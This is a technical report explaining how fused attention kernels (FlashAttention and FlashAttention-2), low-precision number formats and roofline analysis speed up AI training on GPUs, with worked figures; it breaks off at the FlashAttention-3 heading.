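# Hardware-aware efficiency gains in AI training: fused attention kernels, low-precision arithmetic and parallelism

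## How hardware limits the speed of training

Training a large AI model takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, nearly all of it multiplication and addition. Developers run it on specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), often using thousands of them for weeks or months. The cost of a run depends on how many operations the model needs and how many each chip performs per second. That speed is normally well below the maker's specification. Systems engineering narrows this gap by making a given calculation run faster or cheaper on given hardware, rather than by changing what the model learns or how.

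Most work on hardware-aware training efficiency uses three methods. Engineers rewrite kernels, the programs that each carry out one operation on a GPU, so that they move less data. They store numbers in fewer bits. And they split a training run across many chips in a way that keeps all of them busy. These methods help mostly because a modern GPU can do arithmetic far faster than it can fetch the numbers it needs.

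### A training step and the attention operation

A language model is a long chain of matrix multiplications with simpler operations in between. Its weights, or parameters, are the numbers in those matrices that training adjusts. Each training step starts with a new batch of text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the forward pass, the model processes the batch and computes, at each position, a probability for every possible next token. A loss function then combines the errors into a single number, the loss. The backward pass works through the chain in reverse to compute the gradient, which is how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. This requires many intermediate results from the forward pass, so the chip has to keep them in memory or compute them again. Finally, an update rule called the optimizer shifts every weight slightly in the direction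 that lowers the loss.

Attention lets each token draw on the other tokens in its sequence, and it is a core layer of the transformer, the design behind almost all large language models. The model computes three vectors for every token, a query, a key and a value, each typically 64 or 128 numbers long. For a sequence of N tokens, these vectors form three matrices, Q, K and V, each with N rows and d columns. Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues (2026), in *FlashAttention-4*, write the calculation in three steps: S = QKᵀ/√d, then P = softmax(S), then O = PV. The first step scores every query against every key. The softmax takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials in its row, which gives positive weights that add up to one. The last step uses those weights to average the values. S and P each have N rows and N columns, so they grow with the square of the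 sequence length. At 8,192 tokens, each holds about 67 million numbers, compared with about one million in Q when d is 128, and every layer has many attention "heads", each with its own S and P.

### Inside one GPU

One example is NVIDIA's B200, a widely used and well-documented chip from the Blackwell generation. It contains 148 streaming multiprocessors (SMs), each roughly a small processor with its own arithmetic units and memory. The most powerful of these units are the tensor cores, which only multiply small blocks of matrices. Other operations, such as adding two arrays number by number, run on slower general-purpose units, according to NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide*.

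According to Zadouri and colleagues, the tensor cores of one SM perform 8,192 operations per clock cycle on 16-bit numbers, while the unit that computes the exponentials needed for softmax performs 16. With 148 SMs running at 1.85 billion cycles per second, the chip's peak throughput in that format is about 2.25 PFLOP/s (2.25 million billion floating-point operations per second).

NVIDIA lists 36 PFLOP/s for a board of eight B200s, or 4.5 PFLOP/s per chip. That figure applies to sparse computation, in which the hardware skips zeros that follow a fixed pattern. Ordinary training uses dense matrices, for which the peak is half as high, or 2.25 PFLOP/s per chip.

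GPU memory comes in layers, and the fast layers are small. NVIDIA's *Tuning CUDA Applications for Blackwell GPU Architecture* lists 256 KB of registers and up to 228 KB of shared memory per SM. Blackwell chips add 256 KB of tensor memory per SM, which holds the results of matrix multiplications while the tensor cores work on them. Together, these add up to roughly 110 MB beside the arithmetic units across the whole chip. Each SM can read 128 bytes per cycle from its shared memory, or about 35 TB/s across the chip. A further 126 MB of cache sits between the SMs and main memory. All the SMs share this cache, and the hardware fills it automatically.

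The main memory is high-bandwidth memory (HBM). According to NVIDIA's *Components*, the B200 has 180 GB of HBM, with a bandwidth of up to 8 TB/s. *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran, 2025) lists 192 GB, but the difference does not affect the conclusions below. At 180 GB, HBM holds about 1,600 times as much as the on-chip memory. Training needs this capacity because a model's weights and the intermediate results of a training step take up many gigabytes.

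A kernel normally loads its inputs from HBM, computes on the chip and writes its outputs back to HBM, where the next kernel reads them. These transfers are slow relative to the computation. At 8 TB/s, HBM can deliver four trillion 16-bit numbers per second, while the tensor cores can perform 2,250 trillion operations per second. To keep the tensor cores busy, a kernel has to use each number it loads more than 500 times.

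### Arithmetic intensity and the roofline model

Arithmetic intensity puts this requirement into a single ratio: the FLOPs an operation performs, divided by the bytes it moves to or from memory. Williams, Waterman and Patterson, in *Roofline*, built a simple model of computer performance on it in 2008 (they preferred the name "operational intensity"). The model says:

attainable FLOP/s = the smaller of (peak throughput) and (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

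Plotted against intensity, the formula gives a line that rises and then goes flat. An operation under the slope is memory-bound, so its speed depends on bandwidth and faster arithmetic units would not help. An operation under the flat part is compute-bound. Williams and colleagues compared two generations of an AMD processor. The newer one had slightly more than four times the peak throughput but the same memory bandwidth, so the point where the line flattens moved from 1.0 to 4.4 FLOPs per byte. A program with an intensity below 1 gained nothing from the new arithmetic units.

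For the B200, the corner is at its break-even intensity for 16-bit numbers, which is 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s divided by 8 × 10¹² bytes per second, or about 281 FLOPs per byte.

Multiplying two square matrices with n rows and n columns takes about 2n³ FLOPs. With 2 bytes per number, reading both inputs and writing the result moves 6n² bytes, so the intensity is about n/3 FLOPs per byte. For n = 8,192, it is about 2,730, nearly ten times the break-even intensity. The arithmetic takes at least 0.49 milliseconds and the memory traffic at least 0.05 milliseconds. A good kernel does both at the same time, so the traffic adds almost no time.

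A ReLU, an elementwise operation that replaces every negative number with zero, is then applied to the result. It performs one operation for each number, reads 2 bytes and writes 2 bytes, so its intensity is 0.25 operations per byte. At that intensity, the roofline limit is 2 TFLOP/s, less than a thousandth of the chip's peak. Elementwise work runs on the general-purpose units, which have a lower peak of about 75 TFLOP/s, but the ReLU's intensity is still far below their break-even of about 9. The ReLU takes about 34 microseconds, which is 7% of the multiplication's time for 0.006% of its arithmetic.

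Most of those 34 microseconds are avoidable. If the kernel that multiplies the matrices also sets the negative numbers to zero before writing the result out, the data doesn't have to make a second trip through HBM. A kernel that does several operations in a row like this, without writing the intermediate results to main memory, is called a fused kernel. The softmax in attention is also memory-bound when it runs as a separate kernel, and the intermediate results it reads and writes are the huge matrices S and P. This is why Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022) set out to fuse the whole attention operation in *FlashAttention*.

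Memory bandwidth can limit matrix multiplications too. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines* derives that, in a 16-bit format, a layer's arithmetic intensity is approximately equal to the number of tokens in the batch when the weight matrix is much larger than the batch. A B200 thus needs around 281 tokens per copy of the weights before its tensor cores become the limit. Training easily exceeds this, with thousands of tokens per chip. A layer that processes one token at a time has an intensity of about 1.

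The break-even point has also moved over time. The figures below are for dense 16-bit arithmetic.

| Chip | Peak throughput (TFLOP/s) | HBM bandwidth (TB/s) | Break-even (FLOPs per byte) |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 125 | 0.9 | 139 |
| A100 | 312 | 2.0 | 153 |
| H100 | 989 | 3.35 | 295 |
| B200 | 2,250 | 8 | 281 |

One of NVIDIA's examples, a layer with 1,024 inputs, 4,096 outputs and a batch size of 512, has an arithmetic intensity of 315 FLOPs per byte. That is more than twice the intensity needed to avoid being limited by memory bandwidth on a V100, but only just enough on a B200. HBM bandwidth kept pace with the tensor cores between the H100 and the B200, but the bottleneck moved to shared memory on the chip, because each SM's tensor cores doubled in speed while its shared memory bandwidth did not increase.

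Real kernels fall short of the roofline's upper bound for several reasons. One is that the roofline assumes a kernel reads each input from HBM only once. Two matrices of 8,192 by 8,192 numbers take up 268 MB, which does not fit on the chip, so a kernel has to process them in tiles and fetch some data repeatedly. If it used tiles of 128 by 128 and fetched the inputs for each tile from HBM, its intensity would drop from 2,730 to 64, and an operation that looked compute-bound would be memory-bound. The shared cache prevents much of this repeated fetching if the kernel processes the tiles in a sensible order, so an operation's intensity depends partly on how the kernel is written.

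The model also applies only when there is enough work to occupy the whole chip. NVIDIA gives the example of a single thread that reads 16 bytes and performs 16,000 operations on them. The intensity is high, at 1,000 operations per byte, but nearly all of the GPU is idle. A milder form of the problem is common. On a GPU with eight SMs, twelve equal blocks of work run as a round of eight and then a round of four, which leaves half the chip unused in the second round. How To Scale Your Model reports that even without these problems, H100s and B200s usually reach only 80 to 85% of their claimed peak.

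### Number formats

Both sides of the roofline depend on how many bits each number takes. Computers store fractional numbers in floating-point form, which is like scientific notation but uses powers of two. One bit gives the sign. The exponent bits give the power of two, which determines how large or small a number can be. The mantissa bits give the digits, which determine how closely spaced neighbouring numbers can be.

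| Format | Sign bits | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Largest number | Gap between 1 and the next number | Dense peak on a B200 (PFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 1 | 8 | 23 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.0000001 | 0.075 |
| FP16 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 0.001 | 2.25 |
| BF16 | 1 | 8 | 7 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.008 | 2.25 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 1 | 4 | 3 | 448 | 0.125 | 4.5 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 1 | 5 | 2 | 57,344 | 0.25 | 4.5 |
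| FP4 (E2M1) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 0.5 | 9 |

FP16 and BF16 both use 16 bits but divide them differently between exponent and mantissa. BF16 keeps the full range of FP32 but gives up precision, whereas FP16 is more precise but overflows above 65,504. FP8 has two variants because of the same trade-off between range and precision. They are called E4M3 and E5M2, after their numbers of exponent and mantissa bits. FP4 can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives, so every other value has to be rounded to one of these.

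The advantage of such coarse numbers is speed. Going from BF16 to FP8 halves the bytes moved and doubles the peak throughput, so both memory-bound and compute-bound operations can run up to twice as fast. The break-even intensity also doubles, to about 563 FLOPs per byte, but so does the intensity of a matrix multiplication, because each number takes one byte instead of two. The number of tokens a chip needs to stay busy therefore hardly changes.

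Chip makers have been increasing throughput most for low-precision formats. NVIDIA's preliminary figures for Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, show dense BF16 throughput rising from 2.25 to 4 PFLOP/s per chip, and throughput for training in the company's FP4 format rising from 9 to 35 PFLOP/s. Developers who keep training in 16-bit formats will therefore miss most of the improvement.

### Measuring a whole run

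The usual yardstick for a complete training run is model FLOP utilization, or MFU. It compares the arithmetic that the model itself requires with what the chips could do in theory:

MFU = (6 × parameters × tokens per second) ÷ (number of chips × peak throughput per chip)

Training takes about 6 FLOPs per parameter per token. The forward pass uses 2, because each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass uses about 4, because it computes gradients for the intermediate results as well as for the weights. Suppose a model with 8 billion parameters trains on 64 B200s in BF16 at 1.2 million tokens per second. This requires 6 × 8 × 10⁹ × 1.2 × 10⁶ = 5.76 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. The chips have a combined peak of 1.44 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, so the model FLOPs utilization (MFU) is 40%.

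MFU counts only useful work, so it rightly excludes operations that a chip repeats to save memory. The factor of 6 also leaves out the multiplications inside attention, which is a small omission for short texts but a serious one for very long ones. MFU also depends on which format's peak speed is in the denominator. If the run above switched its arithmetic to FP8 and became 1.5 times as fast, its MFU against the FP8 peak would fall from 40% to 30%, even though the run would cost less. MFU is therefore a poor guide for comparing runs in different formats.

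Making one kernel faster speeds up the whole training run by a smaller factor, because the rest of the run takes as long as before. This limit is known as Amdahl's law. If an operation takes a share p of the running time and becomes s times as fast, the whole run becomes 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s) times as fast. For example, if attention takes 30% of each training step and becomes three times as fast, the step takes 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8 of its former time, a speedup of 1.25. Even an infinitely fast attention kernel would give a speedup of only 1.43.

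Hardware-aware efficiency gains can be compared with other kinds of AI progress in terms of effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If a new training method reaches the old results with half the FLOPs, a run of 10²⁵ FLOPs with that method has an effective compute of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOPs relative to the old method. The compute-equivalent gain of an improvement is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match it, which is 2 in this example.

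Systems engineering is a little hard to classify in this accounting. A better kernel lets the same chips perform more FLOPs in a month, but it doesn't reduce the number a model needs. The benefit therefore tends to appear as a larger training run, which is easy to mistake for the result of spending more on hardware.

How much of the growth in effective compute came from this work, and can coding agents do it? Coding agents are language models that write, run and revise code over many steps without a person directing each one. The answers bear on the claim that an AI system would have to understand its own weights before it could improve itself. An engineer can double the speed of a matrix multiplication without knowing what any number in the matrix means. So if such work accounts for much of past progress and agents can do it, AI systems could speed up the development of their successors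 without understanding their own weights.

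## Rewriting attention to move less data

FlashAttention is the best-known example of speeding up a model without changing its learned weights. Dao and colleagues designed it to compute the same output as standard attention while moving far less data between HBM and the chip. It made attention several times faster on 2022 GPUs. Its memory use grows linearly with text length rather than quadratically.

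### What standard attention writes to HBM

Standard attention runs its three steps as separate kernels. The first kernel reads Q and K and writes the score matrix S to HBM. The second reads S, applies the softmax and writes P. The third reads P and V and writes the output O.

For one attention head with 4,096 tokens, a head dimension d of 128 and 16-bit numbers, the inputs Q, K and V and the output O take up about 1 MB each, or 4 MB together. S and P each have 4,096 × 4,096 entries and take up about 34 MB. The kernels write and read each of these two matrices once, which adds 134 MB of traffic. On an A100, the chip that Dao and colleagues used, moving all of this data takes at least 69 microseconds, while the arithmetic takes about 28. The arithmetic intensity is about 62 FLOPs per byte, well below the A100's break-even of 153. If S and P never left the chip, the intensity could reach 2,048.

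Extra operations on the score matrix make this worse. Language models mask some scores so that a token cannot draw on later tokens, and some training runs also set random entries of P to zero (dropout). Each of these operations adds another read from and write to HBM if it runs as its own kernel. The backward pass also needs P, so a standard implementation has to store it. In a model with 24 layers of 16 heads, the P matrices for a single sequence of 4,096 tokens would take up about 13 GB.

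Fusing the three kernels would reduce data movement, but a softmax is harder to fuse than a ReLU because each result depends on every score in its row rather than on a single number. A kernel that processes 128 rows at a time to use the tensor cores efficiently would have to hold about 1 MB of scores before it could finish any of them, while an SM on an A100 has only 192 KB of combined L1 cache and shared memory.

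### Computing the softmax in pieces

To calculate a softmax, a computer first subtracts the largest score in the row from every score. This prevents overflow, since the exponential of 89 is already too large for FP32. The subtraction divides the numerator and denominator by the same factor, so the result doesn't change. The calculation takes one pass over the row to find the maximum, another to compute the sum and a third to produce the weights.

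In *Online normalizer calculation for softmax*, Milakov and Gimelshein (2018) merged the first two passes by correcting the sum whenever a larger score appears. The same correction works for blocks of scores, and for the output as well as the sum.

Suppose a kernel has processed some of the scores x in a row. It has kept their maximum m₁, the sum ℓ₁ of e^(x−m₁), and the output so far, O₁, which is the average of the corresponding values weighted by those exponentials. A new block of scores has its own maximum m₂, sum ℓ₂ and average O₂. The maximum of everything seen so far is:

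m = max(m₁, m₂)

The two sums used different maxima, so they have to be put on the same footing before the kernel can add them. Since e^(x−m) = e^(x−m₁) × e^(m₁−m), one multiplication corrects every old term at once:

ℓ = e^(m₁−m) ℓ₁ + e^(m₂−m) ℓ₂

Multiplying an average by its sum gives back the weighted total of the values, which follows the same rule:

O = (e^(m₁−m) ℓ₁O₁ + e^(m₂−m) ℓ₂O₂) ÷ ℓ

The individual scores no longer appear, so the kernel can discard them.

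For example, let the first block of scores be (1, 3) and the second (2, 5). The first block gives m₁ = 3 and ℓ₁ = e⁻² + 1 = 1.1353. The second gives m₂ = 5 and ℓ₂ = e⁻³ + 1 = 1.0498. The overall maximum is 5, so the first sum shrinks by a factor of e⁻², or 0.1353, and the second stays as it is:

ℓ = 0.1353 × 1.1353 + 1.0498 = 1.203

Summing over all four scores directly gives e⁻⁴ + e⁻² + e⁻³ + 1, which is also 1.203. If the four values are 10, 20, 30 and 40, the output is 18.81 after the first block and 36.88 after the second. Ordinary softmax also gives 36.88.

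Milakov and Gimelshein proved by induction that the running sum is always correct. A kernel can also merge blocks in any order, so different parts of a chip can work on different blocks at the same time. Their method cut the memory accesses per score from four to three, which made the softmax up to 1.3 times as fast on a V100. They noted that fusing the softmax with the layer before it would save another memory access but would be harder.

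### The FlashAttention procedure

FlashAttention fuses the softmax with the matrix multiplications on both sides of it. It divides Q, K and V into blocks of rows small enough to fit in on-chip memory, which is called tiling. With 100 KB of on-chip memory and a head dimension of 64, the original formula gives blocks of about 200 rows for K and V and 64 rows for Q. The kernel then works as follows:

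1. Load one block of K and the matching block of V from HBM.
2. Load one block of Q, along with the current output, maximum and sum for each of its rows.
3. Multiply the queries by the keys to get a small tile of S, and apply any mask.
4. Find the maximum of each row of the tile, take the exponentials and add them up.
5. Multiply the exponentials by the block of V, and merge the result into the output with the update rules above.
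6. Write the output, maximum and sum back to HBM, and return to step 2 for the next block of Q. After the last block of Q, return to step 1 for the next block of K and V.

The output is complete once the kernel has processed every block of K and V. S and P exist only as tiles on the chip. The only extra data in HBM is the maximum and sum for each row.

Compilers could already fuse simple elementwise operations in 2022, but fusing attention requires rearranging the softmax first. PyTorch, the usual framework for building AI models, also didn't let programmers control which level of memory held a piece of data. Dao and colleagues therefore wrote the kernel in CUDA, NVIDIA's lower-level language for GPUs.

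### Recomputing scores in the backward pass

The gradients of Q, K and V all depend on P, which FlashAttention does not store. The backward pass recomputes it tile by tile from Q and K. This is simpler than the forward pass because the final maximum and sum of each row are already known, so nothing needs rescaling.

The gradient calculation also needed rearranging. The gradient of a score is P × (dP − D), where dP is the gradient of the corresponding entry of P and D is the sum of P × dP over the whole row. Computing D this way would again require a full row of N entries. Dao and colleagues showed that D equals the dot product of that row's output and the output's gradient, each only d numbers long.

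Recomputing intermediate results was an established way to save memory, but it normally takes extra time. In a fused attention kernel, it saves time as well. With a head dimension of 64, recomputing a score takes 128 FLOPs, or about 0.4 picoseconds at an A100's peak throughput. Writing the score to HBM and reading it back moves 4 bytes, which takes about 2 picoseconds.

Dao and colleagues tested FlashAttention on an A100 with 1,024 tokens and attention layers shaped like those of GPT-2 medium, a 2019 OpenAI language model. Over the forward and backward passes combined, it performed about 13% more FLOPs than standard attention, but its HBM traffic was 4.4 GB instead of 40.3 GB and it took 7.3 milliseconds instead of 41.7. The time fell proportionally less than the traffic because other factors limited the speed once the kernel had less data to fetch. In the forward pass, larger blocks reduced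 the running time only up to about 256 rows, beyond which arithmetic and other factors limited the speed.

### How much traffic is unavoidable

The kernel reads K and V once, but it goes through all of Q and O again for every block of K and V. Each pass moves on the order of Nd numbers. If the on-chip memory holds M numbers, a block has on the order of M/d rows, so there are about Nd/M passes. The total memory traffic is therefore on the order of N²d²/M, compared with Nd + N² for standard attention.

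For long sequences, the ratio of FlashAttention's memory traffic to standard attention's is about d²/M, where d is the head dimension and M is the number of values that fit in on-chip memory. On-chip memory of 100 KB holds about 50,000 16-bit numbers, so the ratio is roughly 1/12 for a head dimension of 64 and 1/3 for 128. These figures leave out constant factors, but measured speedups followed the same pattern. They were smaller with a head dimension of 128 and on NVIDIA's T4, which has less on-chip memory, and slightly larger on an RTX 3090, whose main memory is slower than an A100's. FlashAttention's traffic still grows with the square of the sequence length, although the memory it occupies grows only linearly.

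Dao and colleagues proved that no single exact algorithm can move less data than order N²d²/M at every on-chip memory size M between d and Nd. Their proof uses only the top of that range, where the formula comes to Nd, the size of the inputs and outputs that any algorithm has to read and write. It therefore left open the possibility of a better algorithm for the on-chip memory sizes of real GPUs.

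Saha and Ye (2024), in *The I/O Complexity of Attention, or How Optimal is Flash Attention?*, proved that no exact attention algorithm can move substantially less data than FlashAttention when on-chip memory holds at least d² numbers, where d is the head dimension. This is true even if the algorithm uses faster methods of matrix multiplication. Memory that holds M numbers can fit about M/d queries and M/d keys, which combine into M²/d² scores. To produce all N² scores, a kernel has to refill the memory about N²d²/M² times, moving about N²d²/M numbers in total. For M below d², they found an algorithm that moves less data than FlashAttention, but GPUs have more memory than that. With a head dimension of 128, d² is 16,384, and one SM of an A100 can hold about 98,000 16-bit numbers. *On Fine-Grained I/O Complexity of Attention Backward Passes* (2024) reached the same conclusion for the backward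 pass.

These bounds hold only up to a constant factor and cover only the traffic between one fast memory and one slow one. They therefore don't rule out the gains that later versions of FlashAttention get from making better use of particular chips.

### Storing less and moving less

The rescaling rule for the output also predates 2022. *Self-attention Does Not Need O(n^2) Memory* (Rabe and Staats, 2021) used it to compute attention without storing the full score matrix. On a TPU, Google's AI chip, and at 16,384 tokens, their program cut the extra memory for attention by a factor of 59 in the forward pass and 32 when it also computed gradients. However, it ran about 13% slower than standard attention in the first case and 35% slower in the second.

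Rabe and Staats think they saw no speedup because standard attention already balanced the TPU's arithmetic and bandwidth well. Dao and colleagues note that the earlier program aimed to reduce peak memory use, while FlashAttention aims to reduce the number of memory reads and writes. A program that reuses a small area of HBM thousands of times occupies little memory but can still move as much data as before. The earlier program also left its backward pass to a general-purpose recomputation tool, which repeated more work than FlashAttention's hand-derived version.

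Dao and colleagues started from the code of NVIDIA's FMHA kernel, which fused the forward pass of attention for sequences of up to 512 tokens but wrote P to HBM for the backward pass. Their contribution was mainly to see that HBM traffic was the quantity to reduce, and to combine known techniques in a single kernel that reduced it in both passes.

### Speedups in training

Dao and colleagues then trained whole models on machines with eight A100s. For BERT-large, an older language model that learns to fill in missing words, the baseline was the code NVIDIA had used to set the speed record in MLPerf 1.1, an industry benchmark. For GPT-2, the baselines were the widely used Hugging Face library and Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's training code for large models.

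| Model | Tokens per sequence | Baseline | Baseline time | Time with FlashAttention | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 512 | NVIDIA's MLPerf code | 20.0 minutes | 17.4 minutes | 1.15 |
| GPT-2 small | 1,024 | Hugging Face | 9.5 days | 2.7 days | 3.5 |
| GPT-2 small | 1,024 | Megatron-LM | 4.7 days | 2.7 days | 1.7 |
| GPT-2 medium | 1,024 | Hugging Face | 21.0 days | 6.9 days | 3.0 |
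| GPT-2 medium | 1,024 | Megatron-LM | 11.5 days | 6.9 days | 1.7 |

The models reached practically the same quality with every implementation. The speedups depend heavily on the baseline. Megatron-LM was already about twice as fast as Hugging Face's code, so 1.7 times is a fairer estimate of FlashAttention's speedup for a developer who had already tuned their training code.

The BERT result is harder to interpret because much of the 15% speedup probably came from other differences between the two programs. Nearly all BERT entries on NVIDIA GPUs in that benchmark round already used FMHA, and FlashAttention was only about 5% faster than FMHA at 512 tokens, which is too little to make a whole run 15% faster.

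The gains were larger with longer texts. On the Long-Range Arena, a set of tasks with 1,024 to 4,096 tokens, training was 2.4 times as fast as with standard attention. GPT-2 small trained in 3.6 days with a context of 4,096 tokens, less time than Megatron-LM took with a context of 1,024. The longer context lowered its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 18.2 to 17.5.

FlashAttention made some tasks feasible for transformers for the first time. In one of them, Path-X, a model receives an image as a sequence of 16,384 tokens, one per pixel, and must decide whether a path connects two points. Earlier transformers had either run out of memory or done no better than guessing. A transformer using FlashAttention got 61.4% right, compared with 50% for guessing.

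FlashAttention made the attention operation up to 7.6 times as fast on GPT-2, a much larger gain than any of the whole-model speedups. By Amdahl's law, the gain for the model depends on attention's share of the running time, which varies with the length of the text. In a typical transformer layer of width w (the length of the vector that represents each token), attention over N tokens takes about 4N²w FLOPs in the forward pass and everything else takes about 24Nw², a ratio of N/6w. That ratio is one sixth for GPT-2 medium at 1,024 tokens and one twelfth for a model eight times as wide at 4,096 tokens. Attention's share of the time used to be larger than its share of the FLOPs because it was memory-bound, and FlashAttention removed that excess.

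More recent kernels also speed up training less than they speed up attention. *FSA* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a kernel for a form of sparse attention that was on average 1.6 times as fast as the previous one, but it made training only 1.09 times as fast. A faster kernel helps far more when attention takes up most of the running time, as in *WaveAlign* (Dai, Han and colleagues, 2026), where it took 86% of the time needed to generate a video of 364,000 tokens.

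### Why approximate attention often saved little time

Before FlashAttention, most researchers tried to make attention more efficient by doing less arithmetic. They replaced exact attention with approximations whose FLOPs grow roughly in proportion to the length of the text. Reformer uses hashing to find the keys likely to matter to each query, Smyrf groups queries and keys into clusters, and Linformer compresses the keys and values into a shorter list. Dao and colleagues timed these methods on an A100. The table gives the combined time for the forward and backward passes in milliseconds.

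| Method | 512 tokens | 1,024 tokens | 4,096 tokens | 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attention (PyTorch) | 2.35 | 8.29 | 124 | out of memory |
| Reformer | 14.6 | 28.7 | 116 | 238 |
| Smyrf | 9.35 | 18.2 | 71.7 | 143 |
| Linformer | 1.55 | 1.60 | 8.04 | 15.7 |
| FlashAttention | 0.95 | 2.55 | 37.5 | 148 |
| Block-sparse FlashAttention | 0.45 | 0.89 | 4.12 | 7.64 |

Reformer was meant to improve on standard attention, but at 1,024 tokens it took more than three times as long. It hashes, sorts and gathers rows, which takes few FLOPs but many trips to HBM, and HBM access was already the bottleneck in standard attention. Linformer was faster than FlashAttention from 1,024 tokens on, because its runtime grows linearly with sequence length while FlashAttention's grows quadratically. However, it was less accurate, averaging 54.9% on the Long-Range Arena against 59.8% for FlashAttention.

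Block-sparse FlashAttention, in the last row of the table, combines the two ideas. It skips whole tiles in a fixed pattern, which reduces its main HBM traffic in proportion to the number of tiles skipped. It was faster than every other method in the comparison and about as accurate as full attention on the Long-Range Arena.

Skipping whole tiles matters because GPUs read neighbouring data much faster than scattered data, and because tensor cores multiply blocks. *Native Sparse Attention* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) argues that selecting individual tokens makes sparse attention inefficient to train, because the scattered reads rule out fast kernels like FlashAttention. When a finished model is running, the paper attributes missing speedups mainly to other causes. Many methods speed up only reading the prompt or only writing the answer, and others let each head pick its own keys, which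 saves little memory traffic in models whose heads share keys and values. The paper's method, developed at the Chinese company DeepSeek, selects contiguous blocks. In a model with 27 billion parameters, it matched or exceeded the average quality of full attention and was considerably faster in both the forward and backward passes on texts of 64,000 tokens.

With modern kernels, the actual speedup of sparse attention has come fairly close to the theoretical one. Dai and colleagues tested four sparse methods for video generation on an H100 that each computed only 18 to 29% of the blocks. All four changed attention from compute-bound to memory-bound, because their irregular reads made poor use of the chip's shared cache. Even so, the speedups implied by their FLOP counts were only 1.09 to 1.26 times the measured ones. Reordering the queries so that neighbouring SMs needed the same keys recovered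 most of the loss.

Linear attention drops the softmax so that its cost grows only in proportion to text length. *Gated Linear Attention Transformers with Hardware-Efficient Training* (2023) reports that the form with the fewest FLOPs was not the fastest, and that most existing implementations of a better-balanced form were slower than FlashAttention at 2,000 to 4,000 tokens because they ignored memory traffic. *Tiled Flash Linear Attention* (2025) describes kernels that are designed around that traffic and beat FlashAttention. Engineering is still an obstacle, however. The Chinese developer MiniMax returned to full attention for its M2 model, partly because many linear designs are memory-bound even during training, according to the company's *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* Quality was another reason. MiniMax has since chosen a new sparse attention mechanism for M3, according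 to VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism*.

Approximate attention changes what the model computes, so developers have to train models with it to find out whether they get worse. FlashAttention computes the same function as standard attention, so developers can test it by comparing the two outputs.

### What the inventors needed to know

To invent FlashAttention, Dao and colleagues had to know the size and speed of each level of GPU memory and how a GPU runs a kernel. They also needed the algebra of the softmax, enough calculus to derive its gradients by hand, and the skill to write it all in CUDA. The work required no knowledge of a trained model's weights. Their main comparison of attention methods used random vectors as the queries, keys and values. They trained GPT-2 to confirm that the new kernel gave the same results, but this only required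 comparing the validation curves, which nearly coincided.

FlashAttention is algebraically exact, but formulas that are equal in algebra can give different results once a computer rounds them. For more than two years, users reported that GPT-2 training with FlashAttention in BF16 could run normally for thousands of steps before the loss suddenly jumped and training failed. Qiu and Yao (2025), in *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*, reproduced the failure and traced it to the shortcut for D in the backward pass, which uses the output O. Rounding errors in O tended to go in the same direction, so they built up over many steps instead of cancelling out. Training became stable again when Qiu and Yao calculated D from P and its gradient instead. They ruled out tiling as the cause because training still failed when a single block covered the whole sequence.

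They found this by tracking the size of the weight matrices in each layer, which led them to the second layer and then to a few of its attention heads, where the activations had a similar structure from one token to the next. They eventually fixed the problem with a small change to the kernel's arithmetic that removed the bias in the rounding.

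## Adapting the attention kernel to each new chip

Tiling and the online softmax work on any GPU, but a kernel that uses them can be fast on one chip and slow on the next. Once FlashAttention had removed most of the HBM traffic, its speed depended on details inside the chip, such as how evenly the kernel divides work among the SMs and whether slower units delay the tensor cores. These details change with every GPU generation. The developers have rewritten the kernel three times since 2022, each time to address a different bottleneck.

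### FlashAttention-2 on the A100

The first FlashAttention reached only 30 to 50% of an A100's peak throughput in the forward pass and 25 to 35% in the backward pass. Good matrix multiplication kernels reach 80 to 90%. *FlashAttention-2* (Dao, 2023) traced the gap mainly to how the kernel divided its work.

A GPU groups a program's threads into warps of 32, and several warps form a thread block, which runs on one SM. FlashAttention used one thread block for each attention head of each sequence. Long texts usually come in small batches, so there can be too few blocks to occupy every SM. A single long text with 16 heads, for example, would leave 92 of an A100's 108 SMs idle.

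FlashAttention-2 also splits each sequence. The output for one query doesn't depend on the output for another, so each block of queries can have its own thread block, which loops over all the keys and values. With 8,192 tokens and blocks of 128 queries, the same 16 heads give 1,024 thread blocks. Phil Tillet had already used this arrangement in a version of the kernel written in Triton, a higher-level GPU programming language. Dao also changed how each thread block divides its work. The first version split the keys and values among the warps, which then had to add up their partial results through shared memory. FlashAttention-2 splits the queries instead, so each warp computes its own rows of the output without that step.

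The other change reduced arithmetic outside the tensor cores. An A100 can perform 312 TFLOP/s of 16-bit matrix multiplication but only 19.5 TFLOP/s of ordinary FP32 arithmetic, so the same number of ordinary operations takes 16 times as long. The original kernel divided the output by the running sum after every block of keys. FlashAttention-2 accumulates the undivided output and divides once at the end.

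These changes made attention about twice as fast. The forward pass reached up to 230 TFLOP/s, or 73% of peak, and the backward pass up to 63%. Training sped up more with longer contexts. A model with 2.7 billion parameters and a context of 8,000 tokens went from 175 to 225 TFLOP/s per chip, while one with 1.3 billion parameters and a context of 2,000 tokens went from 189 to 196. Dao reports the 225 TFLOP/s as an MFU of 72%, but the formula counts the half of the attention scores that the mask removes. Excluding that half, the MFU would be about 60% for a model with the usual shape for this size (32 layers of width 2,560).

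### FlashAttention-3 on the H100

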